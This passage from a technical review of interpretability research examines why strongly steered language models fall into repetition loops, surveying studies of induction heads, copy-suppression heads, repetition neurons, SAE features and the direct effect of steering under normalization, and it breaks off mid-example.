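The conclusions are further limited because the prompts ask the model to repeat a token. The model is following an instruction, at least until it reaches the requested number of repetitions, so its behavior provides little evidence about how a loop starts when nobody asked for repetition. Wang and colleagues list excessive steering as a different cause of repetition from the one they study.

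### The same loop from different heads

Mahaut and Franzon studied loops that arise without such a request and compared them with loops caused by copying. They took 16,000 sentences from the Pile, cut each off after 50 characters and had Pythia 1.4B continue it with greedy decoding. The model began to repeat itself in 82% of cases. In tests with 1,000 sentences, the 70-million-parameter version repeated itself in 99% of cases and the 6.9-billion-parameter version in 83%.

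They then made two prompts for each loop. The natural prompt contained the original opening and anything the model had written before the loop started. The in-context prompt contained only the repeated phrase, written twice. Both prompts led to the same loop, so any difference inside the model had to come from the text before the loop.

| | Natural prompt | In-context prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the loop's tokens | High from the start | Much lower at first, then rises steeply |
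| Entropy | Low from the start | Drops rapidly after the second copy |
| Heads that favor the loop | Many, to varying degrees | A few |
| Heads that oppose the loop | None to a significant degree | Several, increasingly with each copy |

The difference in confidence partly reflects how Mahaut and Franzon chose the prompts. They kept natural openings that greedy decoding continued with the repeated phrase, so the phrase was bound to be fairly probable there. In the in-context prompt, no preceding text makes the first copy likely. By the later copies, the model's confidence was high in both cases.

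To compare the heads, the researchers trained a simple mapping from each head's output to logits. They then measured how strongly each head favored the loop's next token over the most likely token that would break the loop. Head 12 in layer 8 favored the loop after natural prompts but favored the token that would break it after in-context prompts. Head 2 in layer 10 strongly favored the loop only after in-context prompts.

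Two other heads, head 4 in layer 4 and head 9 in layer 9, supported the loop in both cases. After natural prompts, their support grew little at first and then jumped at the second cycle. By then, the text contained two identical sequences, as an in-context prompt does. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the early repetitions trigger the copying behavior, which would mean that a loop can start for one reason and continue for another. However, after natural prompts, the support from both heads declined after the second cycle while many other heads kept contributing, so the copying heads did not simply take over.

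Sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. Under greedy decoding, one natural prompt, a line advertising a free download of a *Justice League* film, led to a loop about a *Mortal Kombat* download. With top-p sampling, the wording of the loop changed at p = 0.2, and the model wrote about something else at p = 0.6. The in-context version produced the original loop even at p = 1. In general, when the prompt already contained several copies of the repeated text, in-context loops kept their wording at high values of p, while natural ones varied more. The paper's discussion describes the in-context result the other way round, but its measurements and this example both support the result given here.

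This is the best evidence so far that identical loops can have different causes, but it is incomplete. Mahaut and Franzon measured which tokens the heads favored but did not remove any heads. They also did not check whether the two shared heads meet the standard definition of an induction head. The contrast was weaker in the smallest model, which relied on the same two heads after both kinds of prompt.

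Researchers could apply almost the same method to steered models. If steering only starts an ordinary loop, the copying heads should contribute much more to the repeated token's probability once the repeated passage has appeared about twice. If the steering vector produces the loop by itself, the token should be highly probable before those heads contribute much.

### Heads that suppress copying

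Some heads suppress copying. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one in one of the last layers of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers estimate that this process accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

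Unlike an induction head, which matches the current token, this head matches the token the model is about to predict. It should therefore also counteract a steering vector that promotes a word already in the text, as long as the vector is added in a lower layer. A vector added above the head would avoid the suppression, which might be one reason late layers are so fragile, but nobody seems to have tested this.

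The same head also counteracts induction. On repeated sequences of random tokens in GPT-2 Small, the head lowered the logit of the token that would continue the pattern more than any other head did. It also raises the entropy of the model's predictions, while most heads lower it. Removing the head's direct effect on the output changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

Suppression does not always change the model's top prediction. In a test with sentences about two people, these heads made the copied name less likely, but greedy decoding would still have chosen it. McDougall and colleagues did not study loops, so it is unclear how suppression changes as copies accumulate. The heads that opposed Mahaut and Franzon's in-context loops may suppress copying in a similar way, though their role is unknown.

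Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. If researchers disable a copying head, the model predicts the copied token less strongly, so the suppression heads lower that token's logit less. This partly makes up for the missing head. In the test with two names, two suppression heads accounted for 39% of this compensation. The effect of removing an induction head may therefore understate how much the head normally contributes to a loop.

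### When a long run breaks down

A model can also leave a loop because the repetition disrupts its attention. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models that repeat one word for a long time eventually write something unrelated.

Their explanation involves attention sinks, which are tokens that receive an unusually large share of attention. In many models, the first token is a sink, and this seems to help keep the text fluent. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks this token, and a few MLP neurons in the next layer then make its residual stream vector very long. Later layers attend heavily to such vectors.

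The first layer's heads mostly attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, which sets it apart. In a long run of one token, nearly every earlier token matches the current one, so the layer produces almost the same result as for a first token. Yona and colleagues prove that the two results converge as the run grows, because the text before the run has less and less influence. The model then treats the repeated tokens as attention sinks and stops repeating the token. Switching off the responsible neurons greatly shortened these tokens' unusually long vectors.

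| Model | Repetitions needed to create attention sinks |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

Most steering experiments end too early for this to matter. The Eiffel Tower answers had at most 512 tokens, far fewer than the 4,000 repetitions a closely related model needed. A steered loop that fills such an answer could still break down later. Some tokens, such as "dust", did not create sinks in Llama 2. The proof covers only runs of a single token, so phrase loops may behave differently.

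Leaving a loop this way does not necessarily restore good text. In one output, Llama 1 left a single-token loop, in which it repeated "poem", and began an essay about the United States in the nineteenth century. It then entered a phrase loop, repeating a few sentences about industrialization.

### The missing experiment on steered models

No published study appears to have measured or removed induction heads in an over-steered model. All the evidence that these heads sustain repetition loops comes from unsteered models.

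The study closest to this report's topic is *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026). The researchers steered three small models as they answered questions after reading a false statement, such as one placing an Antarctic ridge in the Americas. Their steering vector could make a model either copy the false answer or rely on what it had learned in training. They also measured how much attention the heads gave to the false answer.

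A strength of only 3 made the models copy, while making them ignore the text took a strength of 30 in the opposite direction. Copying therefore seems easy to trigger, at least with a vector designed for it. At a strength of 100 in either direction, perplexity rose sharply and the answers broke down. The study was about short factual answers, so it does not show whether copying heads were involved in the breakdown.

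*Steering Awareness* (2025) disabled attention heads in steered models to find out how the models detect steering. Disabling the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The study did not examine repetition loops.

Strong steering might also interfere with copying. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that steering inside attention heads draws attention away from the tokens the heads normally rely on. The effect probably also depends on which layer is steered. A vector added near the top of the model cannot change what induction heads in lower layers attend to, except by changing the text the model generates. Those heads could still copy any word that the vector makes the model repeat. Srivastav found the most repetition when strongly steering later layers. Induction heads may have contributed to that repetition,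 but the vector alone could also have caused it.

One could test this by disabling induction heads at the start of a steered loop, with random heads disabled as a control. The test would need several steering strengths, because copying may matter less as steering gets stronger. It should also treat single-token and phrase loops separately, because phrase loops probably depend more on copying.

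## Neurons and features that switch repetition on

Components other than induction heads may also promote repetition. Researchers have found MLP neurons that become more active in loops, and SAE features that cause loops when amplified. A steering vector meant for something else might activate such components. In that case, over-steering would cause loops partly because the vector points somewhat towards repetition, as well as because it is too long.

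### Neurons that become more active in loops

A neuron in an MLP is a single number, computed from the residual stream, that controls how strongly the MLP adds a particular vector back to the stream. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity rises when a model starts repeating itself. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They took the start of the repetition to be the point where the repeated sequence appears for the second time, and gave each neuron n a score:

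Δ_n = (average activity in the 30 tokens from that point on) − (average activity in the 30 tokens before it)

The highest-scoring neurons are called repetition neurons. Each model has between 170,000 and 330,000 neurons, but only a few had very high scores, and the activity of the top ones kept rising as the loop continued. The last layer contained the most repetition neurons, and the middle layers had a second, smaller peak.

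A neuron could be active in loops because it responds to repetition, so Hiraoka and Inui also tested whether the repetition neurons cause loops. In 100 new looping texts per model, they set these neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, while setting random neurons to zero removed fewer. The repetition neurons therefore help cause some loops, but most loops continued without them.

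The researchers also ran the opposite experiment. In 100 texts without loops, they added 1.0 to the activity of the repetition neurons from the 51st token onwards. The more neurons they activated, the more texts began to loop. This experiment is closer to steering. In Pythia, it amounts to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, because each neuron's output vector is constant.

Activating the same number of random neurons caused fewer loops, but still many. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable internal states also contribute to repetition. If so, a large enough disturbance can cause loops even when it has no specific connection to repetition. This would be consistent with steering vectors causing loops just by being too strong.

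The loops did not always start at once. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains when the researchers activated the neurons. It finished its sentence and then began to repeat sentences it had written before the intervention. The neurons seem to encourage copying, since a vector that merely favored certain tokens would not explain why the model reproduced whole earlier sentences in order. Even a constant steering vector could therefore cause a phrase loop by encouraging copying.

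### How these neurons relate to induction heads

Induction heads and repetition neurons do not consistently peak in nearby layers, although one might expect them to if the heads activated the neurons directly. Hiraoka and Inui found some overlap in Gemma-2B, but the highest peak was in layer 14 of 18 for induction heads and in layer 18 for repetition neurons. In Pythia and Llama, the peaks did not line up well. Some early peaks in repetition neurons coincided instead with heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, rather than to the tokens that followed those copies.

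Hiraoka and Inui proposed that neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer produce the copies. Doan and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by silencing repetition neurons in the early, middle or late layers on the pattern-recognition task described in the previous section.

Silencing repetition neurons in the early or middle layers only slightly reduced the share of patterned sequences that the model recognized, but silencing up to 250 in the late layers reduced it by as much as 60%. The model therefore relies on the late neurons to recognize patterns as well as to produce copies. Removing induction heads had a similar effect, and removing both left the model almost unable to recognize patterns. Silencing the repetition neurons also made the model better at classifying sequences without a pattern, which suggests that these neurons bias it towards finding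 repetition.

Silencing the middle-layer neurons reduced repetitive output with little loss of pattern recognition, so these neurons may be a better target for preventing loops than the late neurons or the induction heads. Steering might also cause repetition through them, since a vector added in an early layer could change their activity.

### Features that cause loops when amplified

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that steering in particular directions causes repetition. The experiments used GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which all have publicly available SAEs.

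The researchers wrote eight prompts with repeated words or phrases to decide which layers to search. One prompt repeats "Time is always measured in seconds" twice and then ends with "Time is always". They compared the logit of the token that continues the repetition ("measured") with that of a token that breaks it ("limited"). They then subtracted the second token's output direction from the first's to get a direction in the residual stream, and used its dot product with each layer's activations to measure how much that layer promotes repetition. Middle and final layers contributed most. For Llama, they chose layers 24 and 29 of 32.

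They then steered with every SAE feature in the chosen layers, one at a time, at about twice the original activation level. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the resulting answers had a repeat score of at least 0.4. The score is a weighted measure of how many of a text's words occur more than once. Ordinary text reuses words such as "the", so even unsteered answers scored between 0.15 and 0.37.

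The table shows average repeat scores for questions that ask for lists when the researchers changed all the repetition features they had found in a layer. As a control, they amplified the same number of other features.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Other features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
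| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

A single feature can have a large effect. The researchers list ten repetition features for layer 24 of Llama on these questions, and amplifying the most influential tenth, which is one feature, raised the score from 0.28 to 0.46. The effects were smaller on other types of question. On everyday factual questions, amplifying all the features in that layer raised the score from 0.19 to 0.43, and silencing them lowered it only to 0.17.

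The difference between the repetition features and the control features is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection method almost guaranteed a large one. Yao and colleagues selected repetition features because amplifying them caused repetition, and they took the control features from those that had failed this test. The threshold of 0.4 is also close to GPT-2 Small's unsteered score of 0.37, so a feature could qualify in that model with only a small effect.

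Silencing the features is a more independent test because it wasn't used to select them. Without steering, GPT-2 Small answered one question by repeating "The Godfather", and silencing its repetition features stopped the repetition. This suggests that at least some of the features also contribute to ordinary loops.

Few of the features' labels relate to repetition, so accidental activation seems plausible. The features found for more than one set of questions mostly concern names, times and mathematics. Others respond to *Game of Thrones*, discounts or craft beer. When Yao and colleagues tested whether silencing features damages knowledge, they identified six features related to the words "Rome" and "Vatican", three of which were repetition features.

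Someone steering a model towards a famous place could therefore choose a repetition feature without knowing it. This may have happened in the Eiffel Tower experiment, although the feature used there was in layer 15 of Llama, which Yao and colleagues did not search.

The name "repetition feature" may be misleading. A feature for Rome could cause loops because the model also uses it to represent repetition, or because twice its usual activity disrupts the model. In the second case, the feature is just easy to over-steer. One could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the feature becomes active in unsteered loops unrelated to Rome, much as Hiraoka and Inui did for neurons.

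### Editing Gemma 4 to stop its loops

If models had a general switch for repetition, disabling it should stop many different loops. Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop loops by permanently editing a few components in each of four Gemma 4 models, including the one that repeated "Volans" in its list of constellations. They wanted an alternative to repetition penalties, which can also damage valid text.

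To find candidates, they recorded a looping answer and estimated how silencing each neuron would change the log-probability of the loop's next token, t:

change ≈ −Σ (neuron's activity) × (slope of log p(t) with respect to that activity)

The sum runs over the positions in the answer. A negative result means the neuron supports the loop. The researchers then edited the top candidates and generated complete answers to see which edits worked.

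In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers the researchers had used to choose the edit. On new prompts and random seeds, the same edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers, removing 5 and causing 3 new ones.

The final edits did better on new answers, reducing the number that looped from 46 to 12 out of 384. The edit for the 26B model disabled three experts, which are small alternative MLPs that the model switches between from token to token. The last column compares each edit with five random edits of the same kind and size. "Thinking" means that the model reasons in writing before it answers.

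| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops in 96 new answers, before → after | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 | Only without thinking |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 | Yes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 | Only with thinking |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 → 6 | No |

In E4B, changing only three of 430,080 neurons removed 16 of 18 loops. In the 26B model, however, random edits worked about as well as the chosen one. All 46 loops on the new prompts occurred on four reworded versions of the original prompts, and the two entirely new list tasks caused no loops even before the edits.

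Several results suggest that no single switch turns repetition on. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the analysis on six looping answers from E4B, the neuron rankings had almost nothing in common. Even between answers to the same prompt, the average rank correlation was only 0.06, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the 31B model, it was 0.12. The layer with the strongest effect on the loop token was never the one they had originally chosen to edit.

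Different loops in the same model also seemed to depend on different neurons. When asked to list episodes of *Firefly*, the 31B model often kept repeating the title "The Message", and when asked about *The Wire*, it often kept repeating "The Detail". Silencing only the neurons that ranked highly for both loops left 9 to 11 loops in 64 answers, down from 13. Silencing 1,000 neurons chosen for the first loop and 100 chosen for the second left none.

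In E2B, silencing the three neurons that most supported the "Volans" loop left four of the 13 loops. Those four answers kept repeating the names of various constellations, so other neurons could apparently sustain loops too. Reversing a neuron's sign may work better than silencing it because the neuron then opposes the loop.

The edits also did not make the models finish their answers. With thinking on, the number of E2B's new answers that ended on their own fell from 44 to 33 out of 48. When the researchers allowed the two larger models 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the edits mostly replaced verbatim loops with endless self-correction. The underlying problem remained, which was probably that the models could not recall the facts.

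A similar edit to 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B reduced the number of loops in 400 answers from 74 to 42, but also caused 24 new ones. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that small edits can prevent particular loops, but say they have not found a universal loop circuit. There may therefore be no single set of neurons to monitor, which makes it harder to test whether steering accidentally switches repetition on.

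### Steering protein models away from repetition

If a direction in the residual stream promotes repetition, steering the opposite way should reduce it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models*, tested this in models that generate proteins as sequences of amino acids, of which there are only 20 kinds. These models often repeat a single amino acid (AAAAAA) or a short pattern (AGAGAG), much like the single-token and phrase loops of text models.

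The researchers built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for repetitive proteins from those for varied ones. Repetitive sequences usually fold badly, so the vector could have captured folding quality instead of repetition. To avoid this, they chose two groups of 100 proteins that differed greatly in repetition but had similar predicted folding quality.

They tested the vector on ProtGPT2, which writes from left to right like most text models, and ESM-3, which fills in masked positions in any order. Their diversity score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning less repetition. When ProtGPT2 wrote proteins from scratch, steering at a strength of 1 raised the score from 0.73 to between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on which protein database supplied the varied examples. The best decoding method, a repetition penalty, reached 0.78. In ESM-3, steering improved the score by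 up to 55%.

The vector may partly point from artificial to natural proteins, because the varied proteins came from nature and the repetitive ones from the models. This would help explain why ProtGPT2's folding score also rose, from 0.62 to about 0.71, even though the researchers had designed the vector not to affect folding quality.

Steering worked best at strengths of around 1 to 2. Beyond that, repetition stopped falling and the proteins' folding quality declined, but the researchers do not report that repetition returned.

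### When steering away from repetition brings it back

Pushing too hard away from repetition brought it back in diffusion language models. These models start with random noise at every position and gradually refine it into text, rather than writing one token after another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the ELF family of these models in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*.

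At each step, ELF predicts the finished text and uses this prediction as an input to the next step. This feedback causes much of the repetition. Removing it cut the smallest model's Rep-4 from 7.2% to 0.1%, but also lowered the grammar score from 80 to 52. Doubling the steps from 64 to 128, which gives the feedback more chances to act, doubled Rep-4 to about 15%.

The researchers generated 4,096 texts and compared the feedback in the most repetitive quarter with that in the least repetitive quarter. The difference between the two averages gave them a repetition direction, d. They then subtracted it from the predicted text x before each new step:

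x ← x − λd

Here λ is the steering strength. The table shows the results for the smallest ELF model. Self-BLEU measures how similar the generated texts are to one another.

| Steering strength (λ) | Rep-4 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 29.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 29.8 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 31.3 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 35.9 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 44.2 |

Stronger steering made each text less repetitive but made the texts more alike. Zhang and colleagues report that repetition within texts rises again when the steering becomes too strong, although in these figures it was still falling at a strength of 4. The rise is clearer in LangFlow, another diffusion model, where repetition fell up to a strength of 2 and then rose.

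Yao and colleagues' results indicate that a steering vector that promotes repetition is enough to cause loops. The rebound suggests that such a vector is not necessary, since a strong enough push in the opposite direction also seems able to increase repetition.

In a control experiment, steering along a random direction at a strength of 0.5 raised Rep-4 from 7.2% to 8.6%. The increase is small, but like the result for random neurons in Hiraoka and Inui's experiment, it suggests that a disturbance can increase repetition without targeting it.

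The rebound shows that repetition can return in this way, but not that it does so in ordinary chatbots. A direction that reduces repetition in small amounts may have a different effect far from the model's normal range, so a strong push along it could cause another kind of repetition. The estimated direction also only partly matched the dominant direction of the feedback, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 would be a perfect match). ELF differs from the steered models in the rest of this report because it does not build on its own earlier tokens, and the researchers changed its predicted text instead of its residual stream.

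### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how much common steering vectors overlap with repetition features. For a unit steering vector v and a unit repetition direction r, the overlap is their cosine similarity, c. Steering at strength α then moves the residual stream by αc along r.

By chance alone, the overlap should be small. Two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. With that overlap, steering at a strength of 8, roughly where the Eiffel Tower answers began to degrade, would shift the activations only about 0.13 along r. For comparison, the Eiffel Tower feature reached 4.77 on ordinary text. If c were 0.3, the shift would be 2.4, which might well matter.

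Real steering vectors are not random, so the overlap could be larger. A vector computed as a difference of averages may include a repetition component if one of the two sets of examples contains more lists or stock phrases. The overlap could also differ between behaviors, which might help explain why text collapses at lower steering strengths for some of them. The overlap with r has opposite signs for v and −v, which might explain why steering in one direction can make text collapse when steering in the other does not.

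Cosine similarity at the steered layer would not be enough, however. Later layers transform the added vector, so it could activate repetition neurons near the output even if c is zero. Researchers would also need to run the same text with and without steering and compare the activity of those neurons, with random vectors of equal length as a control. The text must not already contain a loop, because the loop itself would activate the neurons.

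A more direct test would remove the overlap from the steering vector:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

One could rescale v′ to the length of v, then increase the strength until the model loops. If loops began at a much higher strength than with v, accidental activation of r would be a likely cause of the loops under v. If they began at the same strength, r would probably not be responsible, although other repetition directions still could be. The unstable rankings in Gemma 4 suggest that there may be many such directions.

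## How a strong steering vector can cause a loop without copying

A strong steering vector could cause a loop even if it activates no repetition features and no attention head copies earlier text. Part of its effect on the logits, called the direct effect of steering, does not depend on the preceding text. If this effect outweighs everything the model computes from the text, greedy decoding picks the same token at every step.

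### Why a few tokens win

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed the direct effect in a model simple enough for exact proofs. Its vocabulary is divided into groups, one per concept, such as lowercase and uppercase letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and every token is more likely to follow a context from its own group than one from another group. The model has no attention heads or MLPs. It learns one vector per context, and the matrix W turns that vector into logits. The researchers assume the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

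How a token responds to steering depends on what they call its log-odds, M:

M(z) = (average log-probability of token z after contexts with the concept) − (average log-probability of z after contexts without it)

Steering at strength α multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αM(z)), and the softmax then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that only three words could come next and that we steer towards joy:

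| α | "the" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.377 | 0.114 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.499 | 0.410 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.307 | 0.685 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.943 | 0.32 |

"Happy" first becomes more likely, then less likely as "ecstatic" gains probability. A token's probability rises only while its log-odds are above the average for the whole distribution, and this average grows with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those within it. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds keep rising. As α goes to infinity, they share all the probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

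The token that a strong vector favors most can be one that was very unlikely without steering. Log-odds measure how many times more likely the concept makes a token, so a rare word can have higher log-odds than a common one. This might be how a vector meant for refusal led to a loop on "initials" in *EnSToM*, although nobody has checked that vector's effect on the logits.

In this example, entropy rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, so a model could write varied nonsense at a medium strength and loop at a higher one. If many words were already plausible without steering, entropy might fall from the start, and the model could loop without writing varied nonsense first. This may be one reason studies disagree about whether loops or gibberish appear first.

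In the theory, steering with a small strength α also increases the model's average error in predicting its training data, in proportion to α² times the variance of the log-odds. Doubling a weak steering strength therefore roughly quadruples the increase in error.

### What normalization does in a real transformer

The simplified model leaves out normalization. Real transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP step, and again before turning it into logits. A common form, RMSNorm, is

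LN(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of dimensions and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The model then multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* describes LayerNorm, a similar form of normalization, as a projection onto a sphere. The result depends only on the vector's direction, so making the vector ten times longer does not change it.

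A long steering vector therefore makes the later layers read nearly the same input at every position. To see how quickly this happens, take two positions whose residual stream vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to each other and to v. Adding αv to both makes them point in more similar directions:

| Length of αv relative to the residual stream | Cosine similarity of the two positions | Distance between them after normalization, relative to no steering |
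|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A steering vector ten times as long as the residual stream shrinks the differences between positions to a tenth of their original size. These differences carry the information about the text, so the model's prediction depends less on what it has written.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens in the limit. If the vector added at every position is nonzero, the steered logits y(α) of a transformer satisfy

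y(α) → LN(v)Wᵀ as α → +∞, and y(α) → LN(−v)Wᵀ as α → −∞

LN is the final normalization, and W is the matrix that produces the logits. The entries of v must not all be equal if LN is LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of a vector's entries.

The proof follows the vector through the remaining layers:

1. After the last layer, the residual stream is h + αv + R(α), where h is the stream at the steered layer before steering and R(α) is the sum of all later updates.
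2. Each layer computes its update from a normalized input, so R(α) stays below a fixed size however large α becomes.
3. The term αv keeps growing and eventually dominates the sum. The final normalization removes its length and keeps its direction.

The limit does not depend on the prompt or on what the model has written. Greedy decoding must therefore repeat a single token forever, unless two tokens tie for first place or the top token is the one that ends the text.

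With sampling, however, the same mechanism can produce either a loop or varied nonsense, depending on how much probability LN(v)Wᵀ gives its top token. In the simplified model, the logits grow without bound and the tokens with the highest logit take all the probability. In a real transformer, the logits approach fixed values, so other tokens keep some probability however strong the steering is. Sampling then in effect draws each token independently from one fixed distribution. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, 20 tokens in a row have an 82% chance of all being that token. If it has a probability of 0.6, the chance is about 0.004%, and the output is a jumble of the few most probable words.

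This could also explain why steering in one direction breaks the text sooner than steering in the other. With RMSNorm, the limiting logits for −v are the negatives of those for v. If v gives five tokens logits of 10, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the top token has a probability above 0.999. For −v, the logits are −10, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the top probability is only 0.64. Under sampling, the model would loop when steered with v but not with −v, although both vectors have the same length.

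### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They built vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and sycophancy. For each concept, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts expressing it. They compared these with either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt.

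They then followed the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. As predicted, most of these tokens rose and then fell as steering became stronger, while a few kept rising. The tokens with high probability at that strength usually suited the concept:

| Concept | Some of the most likely next tokens at α = 200 |
|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, laughter |
| Evil | horrifying, terror, deadly |
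| Optimistic | cheerful, religious, someday |
| Medical | cardiovascular, patients, diagnostic |

Some tokenizers split words into smaller pieces, and with those tokenizers the top tokens were fragments such as "happ". When a vector favors the first piece of a word strongly enough, the model writes that piece again instead of finishing the word. The "E E E E E" that Llama wrote under Eiffel Tower steering could be an example of this.

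At some strengths and layers, the top token was a full stop or a hyphen rather than a token related to the concept, and the output degenerated. With negative steering, none of the tokens the researchers tracked were related to the concept. The direct effect can therefore account for loops on punctuation, and perhaps on line breaks or "and", even though these tokens have no obvious connection to the steering direction.

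The model's average error on a million tokens of web text also changed as predicted, rising in both directions from its minimum near α = 0 and levelling off at high strengths. The error would level off like this if the model's predictions no longer depended on the text.

The simplified model predicts less reliably which tokens will dominate. When the researchers steered the final layer, the dominant tokens were those with the highest log-odds, but this was generally not true at intermediate layers. When they steered early layers, the dominant tokens were also less often related to the concept. The tests measured token probabilities for single predictions after a fixed prompt, so they show that a few tokens come to dominate, but not how often this leads to loops.

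### The direct effect at ordinary strengths

The direct effect also seems to matter at strengths people use in practice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured it with the logit lens, which converts a vector from an intermediate layer into logits, skipping the remaining layers. Concepts tended to be easier to steer when the steering direction favored the target token more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. If a vector works because it promotes a particular word, making it much stronger should produce a loop on that word.

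But a vector can be useful without favoring particular tokens. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Vectors in lower and middle layers recovered most of these gains, although their direct effect was spread over many tokens. Vectors near the output favored fewer tokens more strongly but worked less well.

The study normalized each vector and multiplied it by the output matrix, which gives the infinite-strength limit. Its results therefore suggest that extreme steering would more often produce single-token loops when applied at late layers, and varied nonsense when applied at middle layers if the model samples. The study did not over-steer its models, so this is an inference. This pattern would fit Srivastav's finding that late layers are the most fragile, though Srivastav used greedy decoding, under which even a slight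 preference for one token can cause a loop.

### Strong steering may weaken copying

Normalization should also make it harder for induction heads to copy earlier text, though this too is an inference. An induction head compares a vector computed from the current position (the query) with vectors computed from earlier positions (the keys). If the vectors at all positions are nearly the same after normalization, the keys are too, and the head can't single out the position that follows an earlier copy of the current token.

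The example from the section on induction heads gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. There, 200 unrelated tokens came before ten copies of a five-token phrase, and a matching position got 50 times as much attention as any other. This corresponds to a lead of 3.9 in the score before the softmax. Steering shrinks the text-dependent parts of both the query and the key, so the lead shrinks by the product of the two factors. If the steering vector itself favors no position, the share of attention on matching positions changes as follows:

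| Length of αv relative to the residual stream | Attention on a matching position, relative to any other | Share on all ten matching positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 times | 68% |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 49% |
| 1 | 7 times | 23% |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 8% |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 5% |

Without any matching, the ten positions would get 4% of the attention. In this calculation, copying almost stops once the steering vector is twice as long as the residual stream. Real heads may be more robust, because they can also use token order, and steering does not directly affect heads below the steered layer.

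Tests by Luo and colleagues provide some support. Fewer than 30 tokens in a 250-token text ordinarily received 80% of a head's attention, and stronger steering drew attention away from these tokens more often. However, they added their vector to the queries inside the heads, which leaves the keys at the steered layer unchanged. Their results may therefore not apply to steering in the residual stream.

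At ordinary strengths, steering seems to depend little on changes in attention. When Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) fixed all attention scores at their unsteered values in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect across three model families. The scores may still change when they are not fixed.

Farahani and colleagues test whether steering stops a model from attending to part of its prompt by looking for a sudden collapse in the highest attention that any head gives to that part. Researchers could apply the same measurement to the tokens that an induction head should copy, to see whether copying fails before loops begin as steering strength increases, or only at higher strengths.

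If copying does weaken in this way, it should contribute most to loops at moderate strengths. At very high strengths, the direct effect would have to sustain the loops mostly by itself.

### A three-word example

A constant vector can also produce loops longer than one token. Consider a model that knows only the words "Eiffel", "Tower" and "is", and sees only the last word. It has no copying heads. Its logits are:

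| Last word | Eiffel | Tower | is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Tower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| is | 2 | 1 | 0 |

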